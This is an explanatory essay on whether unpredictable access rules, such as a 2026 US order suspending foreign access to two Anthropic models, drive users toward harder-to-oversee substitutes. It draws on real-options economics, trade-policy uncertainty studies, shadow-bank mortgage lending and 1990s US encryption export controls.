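# Does volatile technology regulation drive users toward less governable alternatives?

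## What does the claim mean, and what would count as evidence for it?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Within hours the company switched both models off for all customers because it could not reliably determine their nationality.

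Critics have long argued that people find ways round government controls on powerful technologies. The June order revived a narrower complaint, that unpredictable rules in particular drive people towards products that are harder to oversee. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the idea briefly: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, argued that the abrupt arrival and removal of the controls had European and Asian customers looking for "less erratic sources" of AI. Lewis also argued that openly released models appeal to these customers partly because no country can suddenly ban their use.

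If volatile regulation drives users toward less governable alternatives, a safety rule can leave a government with less control than it had before. Regulators who wrongly believe this may hesitate in an emergency without good reason.

### The steps of the claim

The claim is a chain of five assertions. First, with little or no warning, a government or company changes an access rule (any legal or company rule on who may obtain or use a technology, and on what conditions). Second, users revise their expectations, including users the change did not affect, who now think it could happen to them. Third, some of them switch to a substitute, meaning another product, supplier or place that can do the job. Fourth, the substitute is harder for the authority to oversee than the original. Fifth, those users stay with the substitute after the rule is gone.

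The claim is true only if every step in the causal chain occurs. Suppose a sudden rule drives away 300 of a service's 1,000 customers, 250 of them sign up with a competitor under the same laws, and 200 of those 250 return within a month. The departures hurt the service badly, but the authority loses oversight of at most 50 people.

Users can turn to a substitute through displacement or hedging. In displacement, a rule causes use to move from a regulated product or place to another. Hedging is milder, because the user keeps a substitute ready, or gives it part of the work, without leaving the original supplier. In Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, described hedging when he said that large companies used to buy from one AI supplier and that now "no one buys only one". A firm that hedges still sends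 most of its work through a supplier the authority can reach, but it has already set up the alternative, so it can switch faster after the next shock.

The chain may also start without any change of rule. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. On their account, the possibility of being cut off was enough to make others spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems: Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a revived GLONASS in Russia. So users may be reacting to an authority's freedom to change the rule, and to each actual change as a reminder of that freedom.

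### Volatility and strictness

Volatility is how often, how far and with how little warning an access rule changes. People often confuse it with strictness, which is how much the rule forbids at a given moment, however stable the rule is.

Suppose two countries regulate delivery drones. In the first, only the emergency services may fly them, and the law hasn't changed in thirty years. In the second, anybody may fly them, but five times a year the transport ministry bans flights with an hour's notice and lifts the ban a few days later. The first country is far stricter, but a delivery firm there knows it can never use drones, so it buys vans. A firm in the second country can fly on perhaps 340 days a year, but it can't promise a customer a drone delivery on any particular day. If it keeps a fleet of vans in reserve, it does so because the rules are volatile.

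A rule can also be mild and stable, which draws little comment, or strict and sudden, like the June order. Strict and sudden rules cause most of the confusion in this debate because a writer can object to both properties at once. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and says that unpredictability confuses markets. It also says that tighter restrictions will not fully stop valuable technology from spreading, but that would be just as true of a restriction announced five years ahead.

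Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that severe restriction without a supervised alternative moves demand into informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is minimal. This argument is entirely about strictness, so someone could accept all of it and still think that volatility has no additional effect.

### Governability

Governability is how far an authority can identify users, see how they use a technology, withdraw access and hold someone responsible. The idea draws heavily on what the law professor Lawrence Lessig called "regulability" in *Code 2.0* (2006), which he illustrated with two university computer networks of the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. Harvard required each machine to be registered to a member of the university, monitored what it did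 on the network, and could trace actions back to their source. Both networks gave access to the same internet, but they differed in how much an authority could learn about who users were, where they were and what they were doing. Lessig concluded that "what you can't know determines what you can control".

Bank transfers and cash are a more familiar pair. A bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account, and it records the amount, time and recipient of each transfer. It can freeze the account on a court's order, and if something goes wrong there is a named customer to pursue and a licensed bank to fine. Cash is harder to govern in all four respects. A banknote carries no name and leaves no record when it changes hands, and nobody can disable the particular notes in somebody's pocket. A court can still punish a person who pays for something illegal in cash, but the police have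 to find that person by other means.

Governability comes in degrees, though, and a service can have some of the four parts without the others. A prepaid card bought with cash hides the buyer's name, but the issuer still sees each purchase and can block the card. Governability also depends on which authority is trying to govern. A transfer between two accounts in a foreign bank may be fully visible to that country's police but invisible to police elsewhere. When a customer leaves an American AI company for a Chinese one that runs its models on servers in China, the US government loses a means of control and the Chinese government gains one. Whether that counts as a move to something "less governable" depends on which government is meant, and much of the writing on this subject doesn't specify.

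### Export controls, hosted models and open-weight models

The June order was an export control, a rule requiring a government licence before a technology goes to certain countries, firms or people. Until the government approves a licence, the rule has the same effect as a ban, though it is not formally one because the company may apply for a licence.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system of such controls. They cover physical goods and also "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has become a citizen. An order about exports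 could therefore reach Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Regulators usually publish a draft rule and invite comments, which gives everyone affected some months to prepare. The Bureau can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the June order took this form. For volatility, the letter matters more than the content of any particular control because it lets the government change an access rule within hours.

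It is harder to pin down what the control applies to for AI. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer sends questions and receives answers over the internet without ever possessing the model. Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that such remote use is an "export" under existing rules, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to it.

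An open-weight model is one whose weights (trained parameters) anybody can download and run on suitable hardware. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy, which in this respect resembles cash.

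The resemblance is imperfect because few people who use an open-weight model have downloaded it. Many pay a company that runs the model on its own servers, and that company can see what they do and close their accounts, much as Anthropic can. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum from fully closed systems, through various forms of hosted access, to full public release. A figure for customers who "moved to open-weight models" therefore doesn't show who, if anyone, still monitors them.

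### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any case in which an authority changed an access rule:

1. Did users move?
2. Was the destination less governable than the place they left?
3. Did the move last once the rule had eased or gone?
4. Was unpredictability the cause, as opposed to strictness, price or quality?

The claim needs evidence that users move at all, because research on crime prevention shows that displacement can seem obvious and still be the exception. Critics of local measures, such as better locks or lighting in one neighbourhood, have often said that they only push crime to nearby areas. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects. Out of 574 observations, 26 per cent showed displacement, while 27 per cent showed the reverse, with crime also falling in places the project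 had not targeted. Where displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the reduction in the targeted area. These percentages should not be applied to AI users, because switching to another model is much easier than learning a new neighbourhood.

The question of where users go is easy to overlook because newspapers report that customers left but seldom track where they went. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of programmers who use Anthropic's coding tool, reports that many Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8 during the June cut-off. Opus 4.8 is another hosted model from the same company, so the switch did not reduce the authorities' control. How long a shift lasts is simpler to measure in principle, since it only requires someone to keep counting users after news coverage ends. Firms that hedge complicate the count, because they can return to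 their old supplier while keeping the new one on contract.

Cause is by far the hardest of the four to establish, partly because several things tend to happen at once. In June 2026 customers had plenty of reasons unrelated to Washington to try a Chinese open-weight model. Gordon (2026) gives the price of a million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a word) as $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5, about fourteen times as much. Around the same time the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on several benchmarks. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June, but most of those months came before the order.

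A researcher can address rival causes like these with a comparison group. The study of programmers compared people who had been using Fable 5 with people who had not, over the 19 days of the suspension. Another influence could have distorted the result only if it affected just the Fable 5 users, began on 12 June and ended on 1 July. The study also compared the groups across two periods when neither had the model, to see whether their acceptance rates moved together when access had not changed. It measured how often programmers' code was accepted, not which supplier they chose, but the same design would work for studying choice of supplier.

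Even that design would not solve the central problem of separating the effect of unpredictability from the effect of strictness. The suspension was total and came without notice, so any effect on the Fable 5 users is the effect of both together. Isolating unpredictability would require a second group that lost the same model for the same 19 days after, say, six months' warning. Governments rarely give such warning, because an authority frightened enough to ban something outright usually doesn't want to give people time to stock up, so strict rules tend to be sudden as well.

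Displacement is also hard to measure. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of organisations either suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure combines organisations that had evidence with those that only had suspicions, and it does not show how many employees were involved or whether they would have used the tools anyway. Better numbers are hard to get because the less governable a product is, the less anyone can find out about its use. If displacement into hidden channels were common, the data would mostly miss it. Sceptics should therefore be cautious about relying on the absence of evidence, but everybody should be wary of an argument that can explain away any failure to find support for it.

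The choice of cases can also skew the evidence, because failed controls are easier to notice than successful ones. A failure can produce a foreign competitor or a satellite system, whereas a success means that people don't do something. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that history holds a surprising number of promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. The cases that dominate the argument about volatile rules, especially encryption, became famous because something went wrong for the regulator. They can show that displacement happens and how it works, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. The most informative cases are harsh rules that everyone saw coming and mild rules that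 kept changing, because they help separate the effects of volatility from those of strictness.

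## Why might unpredictable rules, rather than strict ones, make people switch?

Leaving a supplier costs money even when the replacement is free. A law firm that has built its document searches around one AI model must rewrite its instructions for another, check that the answers are as good and retrain its staff. Because of these costs, which economists call switching costs, users often stay with a supplier even after a price rise or an access rule has made it a little worse than its rivals.

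Most switching costs are also sunk, so users who change their minds can't recover the money. If the law firm moves and the old model returns a week later on the old terms, the firm has spent the money for nothing. Anyone thinking of moving therefore has to consider what the rule forbids today and guess what it will be next month and next year.

### The value of waiting

Economists analyse such decisions with the theory of real options, set out in Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under uncertainty* (1994). A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. A firm that can invest now or later holds a similar option, which it gives up when it invests.

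*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains the idea with a widget factory. The factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price is equally likely to rise to $150 or fall to $50, and it will then stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so building it yields an expected profit of $300.

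The firm could also wait a year and build only if the price goes up. Half the time it would then spend $800 on a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it would spend nothing. On average, that plan is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable and waiting loses a year's sales.

This result holds only if the firm can postpone the investment but cannot undo it. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because the income lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of learning the price. Still, the option to wait can be very valuable. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under quite ordinary assumptions, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

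Under a volatile access rule, this reasoning applies both to adopting a service and to leaving it. Building on an AI service that the government might cut off is an irreversible investment, so a company that has not yet done so has a reason to hold back. Moving to a substitute is also an irreversible investment, so a company that has just lost a service it already uses may do best to wait in case access returns. A customer that had begun a two-month migration on the first day of the 19-day Fable 5 suspension would have been less than a third of the way through when access returned. If the theory is right, a supplier should lose future customers to volatility before it loses present ones.

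How long users wait before switching depends on how long they expect the restriction to last, and that expectation can change even if the rule doesn't. In *Trade War and Peace*, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2024) use patterns in American imports around the 2018 tariff war with China to estimate that firms at first expected the war to end quickly, and expected a much longer one only after 2020. Users who think a ban will end soon have good reason to wait, but less reason with each month it continues.

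Uncertainty can also encourage spending that produces information. Pindyck changes the example so that the factory costs $1,200 and the firm must build it this year or never. Building it would now lose $100 on average. But if $50 of market research would reveal whether the price will rise or fall, the firm should buy the research and build only if the price will rise, which gives it an average profit of $150. Similarly, a company might pay for a small trial of a substitute even though moving all its work there currently looks like a bad idea. It might also pay extra for flexibility. Pindyck describes a model in which firms choose between cheap equipment that makes one product and more expensive equipment that can make either of two. Software that can send requests to several companies' AI models is a close equivalent of the more expensive equipment.

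Sunk costs also make moves last. Economists call this hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. In Pindyck's example, a strong dollar raises foreign companies' sales in the United States, and the sales continue after the dollar falls. A company that has paid to enter a market has little reason to leave merely because it would not pay to enter today. So volatile rules may produce fewer moves than the anger they cause would suggest, but some of those moves will outlast the rules.

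### Promises that a government can take back

A government could remove much of the uncertainty by promising to leave a rule alone, but only if users believe the promise. A minister can't bind the next minister, and a legislature can usually repeal what it passed last year. Where officials have emergency powers to restrict a technology, whether they keep a promise not to use them depends on what they later consider an emergency.

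Unpredictable rules are a greater risk to customers who depend heavily on a service. A customer who has built a whole business on one service suffers more from losing it than a customer who tried it last week, so threatening to cut off the first customer gives more leverage. The more a customer invests in the service, the more it stands to lose if it misjudges what the government will do. Other countries were in this position with GPS before they built their own satellite systems.

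Pindyck argues that stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives or interest rates for a government that wants to encourage investment. If firms are very unsure about future policy, the incentives may have to be enormous to have much effect. Pindyck applies the same reasoning to investors who have moved money out of a country. They may be slow to bring it back if they suspect that getting it out again will be harder, and they may accept a lower expected return abroad to stay free to move it. A customer who chooses a slightly worse AI model because no government can take it away makes a similar trade.

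This is also why a binding commitment can be valuable even when nothing is currently forbidden. Handley and Limao's *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty* uses a model of exporting firms to show that a trade agreement can benefit exporters even if the barriers they currently face are low or zero, because it makes high barriers less likely later.

### A worked example

Suppose a service is worth 100 a year to a user, and its best substitute is worth 80. The user cares only about the average value per year.

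Under a strict, stable rule, the government permanently bars some uses of the service, which cuts its value to 90. The user stays, because the alternative is worth only 80. Under a volatile rule, the government normally allows everything, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that it withdraws the service for the whole year. The user gets 100 in nine years out of ten and nothing in the other, which also averages 90. The user therefore stays under this rule too, and so far the two rules have the same effect.

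However, losing a service suddenly usually does more damage than the missing service alone, because staff sit idle, deadlines pass, and somebody has to find a replacement over a weekend. If each unannounced loss does a further 150 in damage and has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, the average value of the volatile service falls by 15, to 75. The user then leaves for the substitute, which is worth 80. Under the strict rule the user stays, because the service never disappears by surprise and is still worth 90, even though both rules take away the same amount of service on average.

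The user could also hedge by paying *h* a year to keep the substitute on standby. If the government withdraws the service, the user switches at once, gets 80 that year and avoids the disruption. The yearly average is nine-tenths of 100 plus one-tenth of 80, minus *h*, which comes to 98 − *h*. Hedging therefore beats leaving whenever *h* is below 18.

More generally, let *p* be the yearly chance of losing the service and *D* the cost of the disruption. The three choices are worth:

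- staying without protection: 100(1 − *p*) − *pD*
- staying with a standby: 100(1 − *p*) + 80*p* − *h*
- leaving: 80

When *D* is 150, leaving is better than staying unprotected once *p* exceeds 8 per cent. Hedging with a standby costing less than 10 would still be better than leaving, even if the government withdrew the service every other year.

Advance notice also changes the result, even if withdrawals are just as frequent. If the government announced each withdrawal early enough for the user to set up the substitute in time, the user would avoid the disruption without paying for a permanent standby. The service would be worth 98 a year, minus the occasional cost of setting up the substitute, and the user would stay as long as each set-up cost less than 180.

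The quality of the substitute also matters a great deal. If it were worth 95 instead of 80, hedging would beat leaving only when the standby cost less than 4.5 a year. But with a substitute that good, the user would leave under the strict rule too, since 95 is more than 90. So when a very good substitute is available, an exodus after a sudden ban is weak evidence that volatility caused it, because a predictable ban might have had the same effect.

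In this example, volatility drives users away by disrupting their work, and a user who can buy a cheap backup will do that instead of leaving. This fits Oren Michels's remark that large companies no longer buy from only one AI supplier. Users may therefore react loudly to a sudden rule but move little of their work elsewhere.

The example leaves out one-off switching costs, which make users less likely to leave. Leaving the unprotected service improves the user's position by only 5 a year, from 75 to 80. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a permanent gain of that size is worth about 50 today, so a user who must pay more than 50 to move is better off staying. The example also leaves out risk aversion, which makes the volatile service less attractive. A small business that could not survive a year without income would prefer a certain 90 to an uncertain average of 90, even with no disruption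 cost.

### A tariff threat that nobody carried out

A good test of the theory would be a rule that stayed the same while people's fears about it changed. American tariffs on Chinese goods around 2001 come close. Since 1980, the United States had charged China the same low tariffs as most of its trading partners, but this status had to be renewed every year. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress voted annually on whether to end the status. The House of Representatives voted to end it three times, but China never lost it. In 2000 the average tariff on Chinese goods was 4 per cent, and without renewal it would have been 31 per cent.

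China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent a few weeks later. The tariffs that Chinese exporters paid hardly changed, so Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this episode to estimate the effect of the threat of higher tariffs alone. They expected the threat to have held back exporters who had to spend money to enter the American market, for the reasons in Pindyck's widget example. In their model, only a possible tariff increase discourages entry, because a firm that is already exporting will benefit from any cut.

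The threat was much worse for some goods than for others, so Handley and Limão ranked 3,211 narrowly defined industries by how far the tariff would have jumped if China had lost its status. Between 2000 and 2005, China's exports to the United States grew on average about 3.2-fold in the least threatened third of industries and about 3.9-fold in the rest. The difference remained after they allowed for changes in tariffs, transport costs and other trade barriers, and for separate growth trends in 21 broad sectors.

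Several other checks support their interpretation. If Chinese factories in the threatened industries had simply become more productive, their exports to Europe and Japan should have surged too, but Handley and Limão found no such pattern. If Americans had developed a taste for those goods, imports from elsewhere should have risen, but they did not rise from Taiwan, which joined the WTO at almost the same time but had never faced an annual vote. Uncertainty should matter because of sunk costs, and the effect appeared only in industries where exporting had substantial sunk costs. Handley and Limão identified these industries by how strongly exporting in one year predicted exporting in the next.

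Handley and Limão estimate that exporters before 2001 behaved as if there were a 13 per cent chance each year of facing the high tariffs. Removing most of that threat accounts for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. They calculate that if the threat had returned in 2005, China's share of American spending on manufactured goods would have fallen from 4.5 to 3.3 per cent, even with no change in tariffs.

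However, a threat of higher tariffs not only makes the future less certain but also raises the average tariff that an exporter should expect, which is closer to strictness than to volatility. Handley and Limão separated the two effects by estimating what would have happened if the United States had permanently fixed tariffs at the average level exporters expected, which was higher than the level they were paying. Exports would still have grown by 71 per cent as much. On this estimate, most of the damage came from the risk itself, but the estimate relies on their model because no government ever offered exporters such a fixed tariff.

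Their main critics, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021), argue in *Trade-Policy Dynamics* that the rapid growth in the threatened industries after 2001 could be a late effect of tariff cuts made in 1980. The industries facing the largest threat in 2000 were almost exactly those that had received the largest cuts in 1980. They estimate that trade's long-run response to such cuts is almost four times the short-run one and can take as long as 20 years to be 90 per cent complete. The comparisons with Europe and Taiwan don't answer this objection, because the 1980 cut applied only to Chinese goods entering the United States.

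Alessandria and colleagues fitted a model to trade data since the 1970s to estimate how likely exporters thought they were to lose the low tariffs each year. The estimate fell from 81 per cent in 1981 to between 5 and 10 per cent by the late 1990s. Joining the WTO then reduced it by less than two percentage points. They attribute most of the later growth to a delayed response to the confidence that had built up in the 1980s and 1990s. Handley and Limão's finding of no extra growth in the threatened industries between 1996 and 1999 is evidence against this explanation, because a delayed response should have been visible before 2001 as well.

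The critics accept that uncertainty reduces trade. In their model, the growth in trade was only a third complete by 1985, but would have been about 90 per cent complete if everybody had known in 1980 that the low tariffs would last. They disagree with Handley and Limão mainly about what ended the uncertainty. If the critics are right, exporters came to trust the United States because it renewed the tariffs year after year, and the formal commitment added little. A government that cannot bind itself could therefore still earn trust, but it would have to behave predictably for a long time.

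*Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) estimates a smaller perceived risk from monthly imports. American imports from China rose before each year's decision on renewing the low tariffs and fell after it, because buyers were stockpiling as insurance, much as a user might keep a standby. The pattern implies that buyers saw an average chance of only 3.2 per cent a year that the low tariffs would end. The stockpiling came entirely from the expected rise in tariffs, and uncertainty about that rise reduced it. The difference between 3.2 and 13 per cent matters because, in the worked example above, an unprotected user leaves at a yearly risk of 13 per cent but stays at 3.2 per cent.

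When China joined the WTO, it also cut its own tariffs on the materials and parts that its factories imported. Amiti, Dai and colleagues conclude in *How Did China's WTO Entry Affect U.S. Prices?* that these cuts were the largest source of the gains to the United States. Handley and Limão's comparison with Europe partly addresses this alternative explanation, because cheaper parts should have raised China's exports to Europe as well.

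### Buyers under threat

A Chinese exporter deciding whether to enter the American market is more like a software company deciding whether to build its product on an AI service than a customer deciding whether to leave a service it already depends on. Evidence about buyers is more useful because they choose what to depend on. When China joined the WTO, it also promised not to raise its own import tariffs above agreed limits. Handley, Limão and colleagues (2020), in *Firm Input Choice Under Trade Policy Uncertainty*, estimate that this promise did more than the tariff cuts of 2000 to 2006 to make Chinese firms switch to imported inputs. This suggests that a credible limit on future rules mattered more to these firms than a milder rule.

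Buyers can also leave quickly. On 2 April 2025 President Trump threatened America's trading partners with additional "Liberation Day" tariffs of 10 to 50 per cent, depending on negotiations. De Souza, Li and colleagues, in *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Disruptions*, examined individual import transactions from April to July, during the talks. American firms shifted their purchases from countries at high risk of tariffs to countries at low risk, almost one for one. Total imports did not change significantly, according to Park (2025), in *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Adjustment*, a summary of the same research. These firms did not wait for the uncertainty to clear, presumably because many could find another supplier without a large irreversible investment.

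Some of the costs remained even where the threat was lifted. In a policy brief on the findings, also called *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Disruptions*, Li, Wang and Park note that firms had already paid to rearrange their supply chains by the time negotiations lowered any tariffs. SupplyChainBrain's *One Year on from ‘Liberation Day’* describes American companies that protected themselves without leaving, by adding backup suppliers and holding larger stocks, but this is a trade publication's impression and doesn't show how common the practice was.

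The 2025 episode clearly shows displacement under threat, but it doesn't isolate the effect of volatility. Countries with a high risk of tariffs also had high expected tariffs, so a firm that cared only about average cost would have moved in the same direction. The availability of alternatives also affects the response to actual tariffs. Handley, Kamal and Monarch (2024), in *Supply Chain Adjustments to Tariff Shocks*, found that during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, American imports fell less for products that came from only a few suppliers.

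This trade evidence is a weak guide to governability. An importer who swaps a Chinese supplier for a Vietnamese one still brings the goods through American customs, where officials can inspect and tax them as before. A tariff also makes a product more expensive, whereas an order like the one of June 2026 makes it unavailable overnight. Losing the product is probably more disruptive, but a percentage estimated from tariffs doesn't measure how much more.

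### When rules moved mortgages to less regulated lenders

American mortgage lending shifted toward less supervised firms between 2007 and 2015. Shadow banks are lenders that do not take deposits and therefore escape much of the regulation that applies to banks. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled over that period, according to Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*. Growth was especially fast among lenders that operated mainly online.

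Buchak and colleagues studied four changes that burdened ordinary banks after the financial crisis. Regulators raised capital requirements, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners. They also treated mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments for a fee, less favourably. Banks faced lawsuits over mortgages. The government closed one supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and moved its work to another agency. Each change burdened lenders more in some parts of the country than in others, so Buchak and colleagues could compare places before and after each change.

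Buchak and colleagues found that banks lent less where their regulatory burden had grown, and that shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, they attributed about 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to technology, a split that depends on the model. Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’* reported on a 2017 draft that also found regulation to be the larger cause, with up to 55 per cent for regulation and 35 per cent for technology.

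The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, so price does not explain their success. Buchak and colleagues think borrowers were paying for a better service. A count of customers who left the banks would have included both these borrowers and those whom regulation had pushed out.

The study is about strictness. The four changes made banking more burdensome, and Buchak and colleagues did not test whether more warning would have reduced their effect. The switch also happened differently from the one in the worked example. Banks pulled back and other lenders took up part of the business, rather than borrowers weighing the risk of losing their bank and deciding to leave. The nearest parallel in AI would be a provider that stopped serving some customers because compliance had become too expensive, leaving them to find whatever alternative they could.

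Shadow banks were also not fully independent of the government. Online lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Chicago Booth. These are government-sponsored companies that keep money flowing into mortgages. By changing the terms of that support, the authorities could still influence lenders that they did not supervise as banks. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need similar government support.

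## Did US encryption export controls in the 1990s push users to foreign and free software?

For much of the 1990s, the US government classed encryption software as a munition. An American company could sell strong encryption to anyone in the United States, but it needed a licence to export the same product. Strong encryption spread around the world anyway, so people arguing about the AI controls of 2026 often cite this history. It is much less clear that the controls drove users to foreign and free products, or that unpredictable rules were a major cause.

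### What the government controlled

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and an attacker who doesn't have it can try every possible key. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), therefore takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one. Nobody had publicly shown a way to break 128-bit encryption.

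The usual export limit was a 40-bit key, which soon offered little protection. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to decrypt a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, according to *Export Controls* (1996), part of a National Research Council expert committee's study of encryption policy. By January 1997 breaking a 40-bit key took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

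Exporters faced very different rules depending on which of two government departments licensed their product. The State Department controlled items on the Munitions List. It had no deadline for deciding on a licence and could refuse one on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department controlled goods with both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a comparable product existed abroad.

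One obvious objection to export controls is that forbidding a sale achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Export law addresses this objection through a test of "foreign availability." Congress first recommended in 1969 that licensing officials consider foreign availability, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), but the State Department was free to ignore it. When President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, his order suspended the test for these products. Officials could still consider foreign products but could not be compelled to. Clinton argued that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that litigating the question could expose classified information, according to his order as reproduced in the Bureau of Export Administration's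 *Encryption (Section 742.15)*.

The State Department also made exceptions to the 40-bit limit. It usually let banks and the foreign offices of American companies have stronger encryption, but only after examining each case. Much of this practice was unwritten.

### How the rules changed

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's easier system. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without inviting public comment.

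The Clinton administration then tried to make strong encryption acceptable by ensuring that the government could obtain the keys. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both parts. Almost all the written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. After industry objected strongly to government agencies holding the keys, officials proposed versions in which private companies would hold them, and renamed the idea "key recovery". Opponents called these versions Clipper II and Clipper III.

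The rules that accompanied the 1996 transfer used export permission to push companies to adopt key recovery. After one review, a company could export encryption of any strength if the product included key recovery. It could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if it promised to develop a key-recovery system in that time. Licences for these products lasted six months, and the government would not renew them if the company fell behind.

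In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government dropped this condition for 56-bit products. It also allowed stronger encryption for insurers, medical users and some online merchants, as it already had for banks. A year later it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. It issued the rules in January 2000 and further eased exports to the European Union and several other countries that October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

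The encryption rules changed often, but nearly always to allow more access. The changes mostly let foreign customers buy products that had been unavailable to them, whereas the June 2026 order took away a product that customers were already using. The closest equivalent to that sudden loss was the risk that a supplier would fail to get its six-month licence renewed.

### Counting foreign products

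The best-known evidence of displacement is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey that updated a list kept since 1993 by Trusted Information Systems, a security company. The researchers posted requests on specialist mailing lists, searched the web and read trade magazines and buyers' guides. They found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES.

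Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones, though earlier evidence was less favorable. By 1996 Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth. When the National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures, it found basic mistakes. One British product accepted a key made from a single letter. A Danish one used DES, nominally with 56-bit keys, but users had to type the key as eight ordinary characters, so anyone who chose only lower-case letters would have had less protection than a 40-bit key provides. The committee did not think American security products were better on average, so these examples mainly show that a product's advertised strength may not be its real strength.

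Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition lobbying against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the survey's authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These ties gave the researchers a strong incentive to search hard for products, but they are no reason to think any products were invented.

The bigger problem is that a list of products can't show why anyone made or bought them. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that the technology was not slipping away from the United States, since many countries already had the expertise. Ten of the 15 designs submitted for the US government's next encryption standard came from abroad. The internet was also growing quickly, so a German or Japanese company would have had reason to make encryption products even without US export controls.

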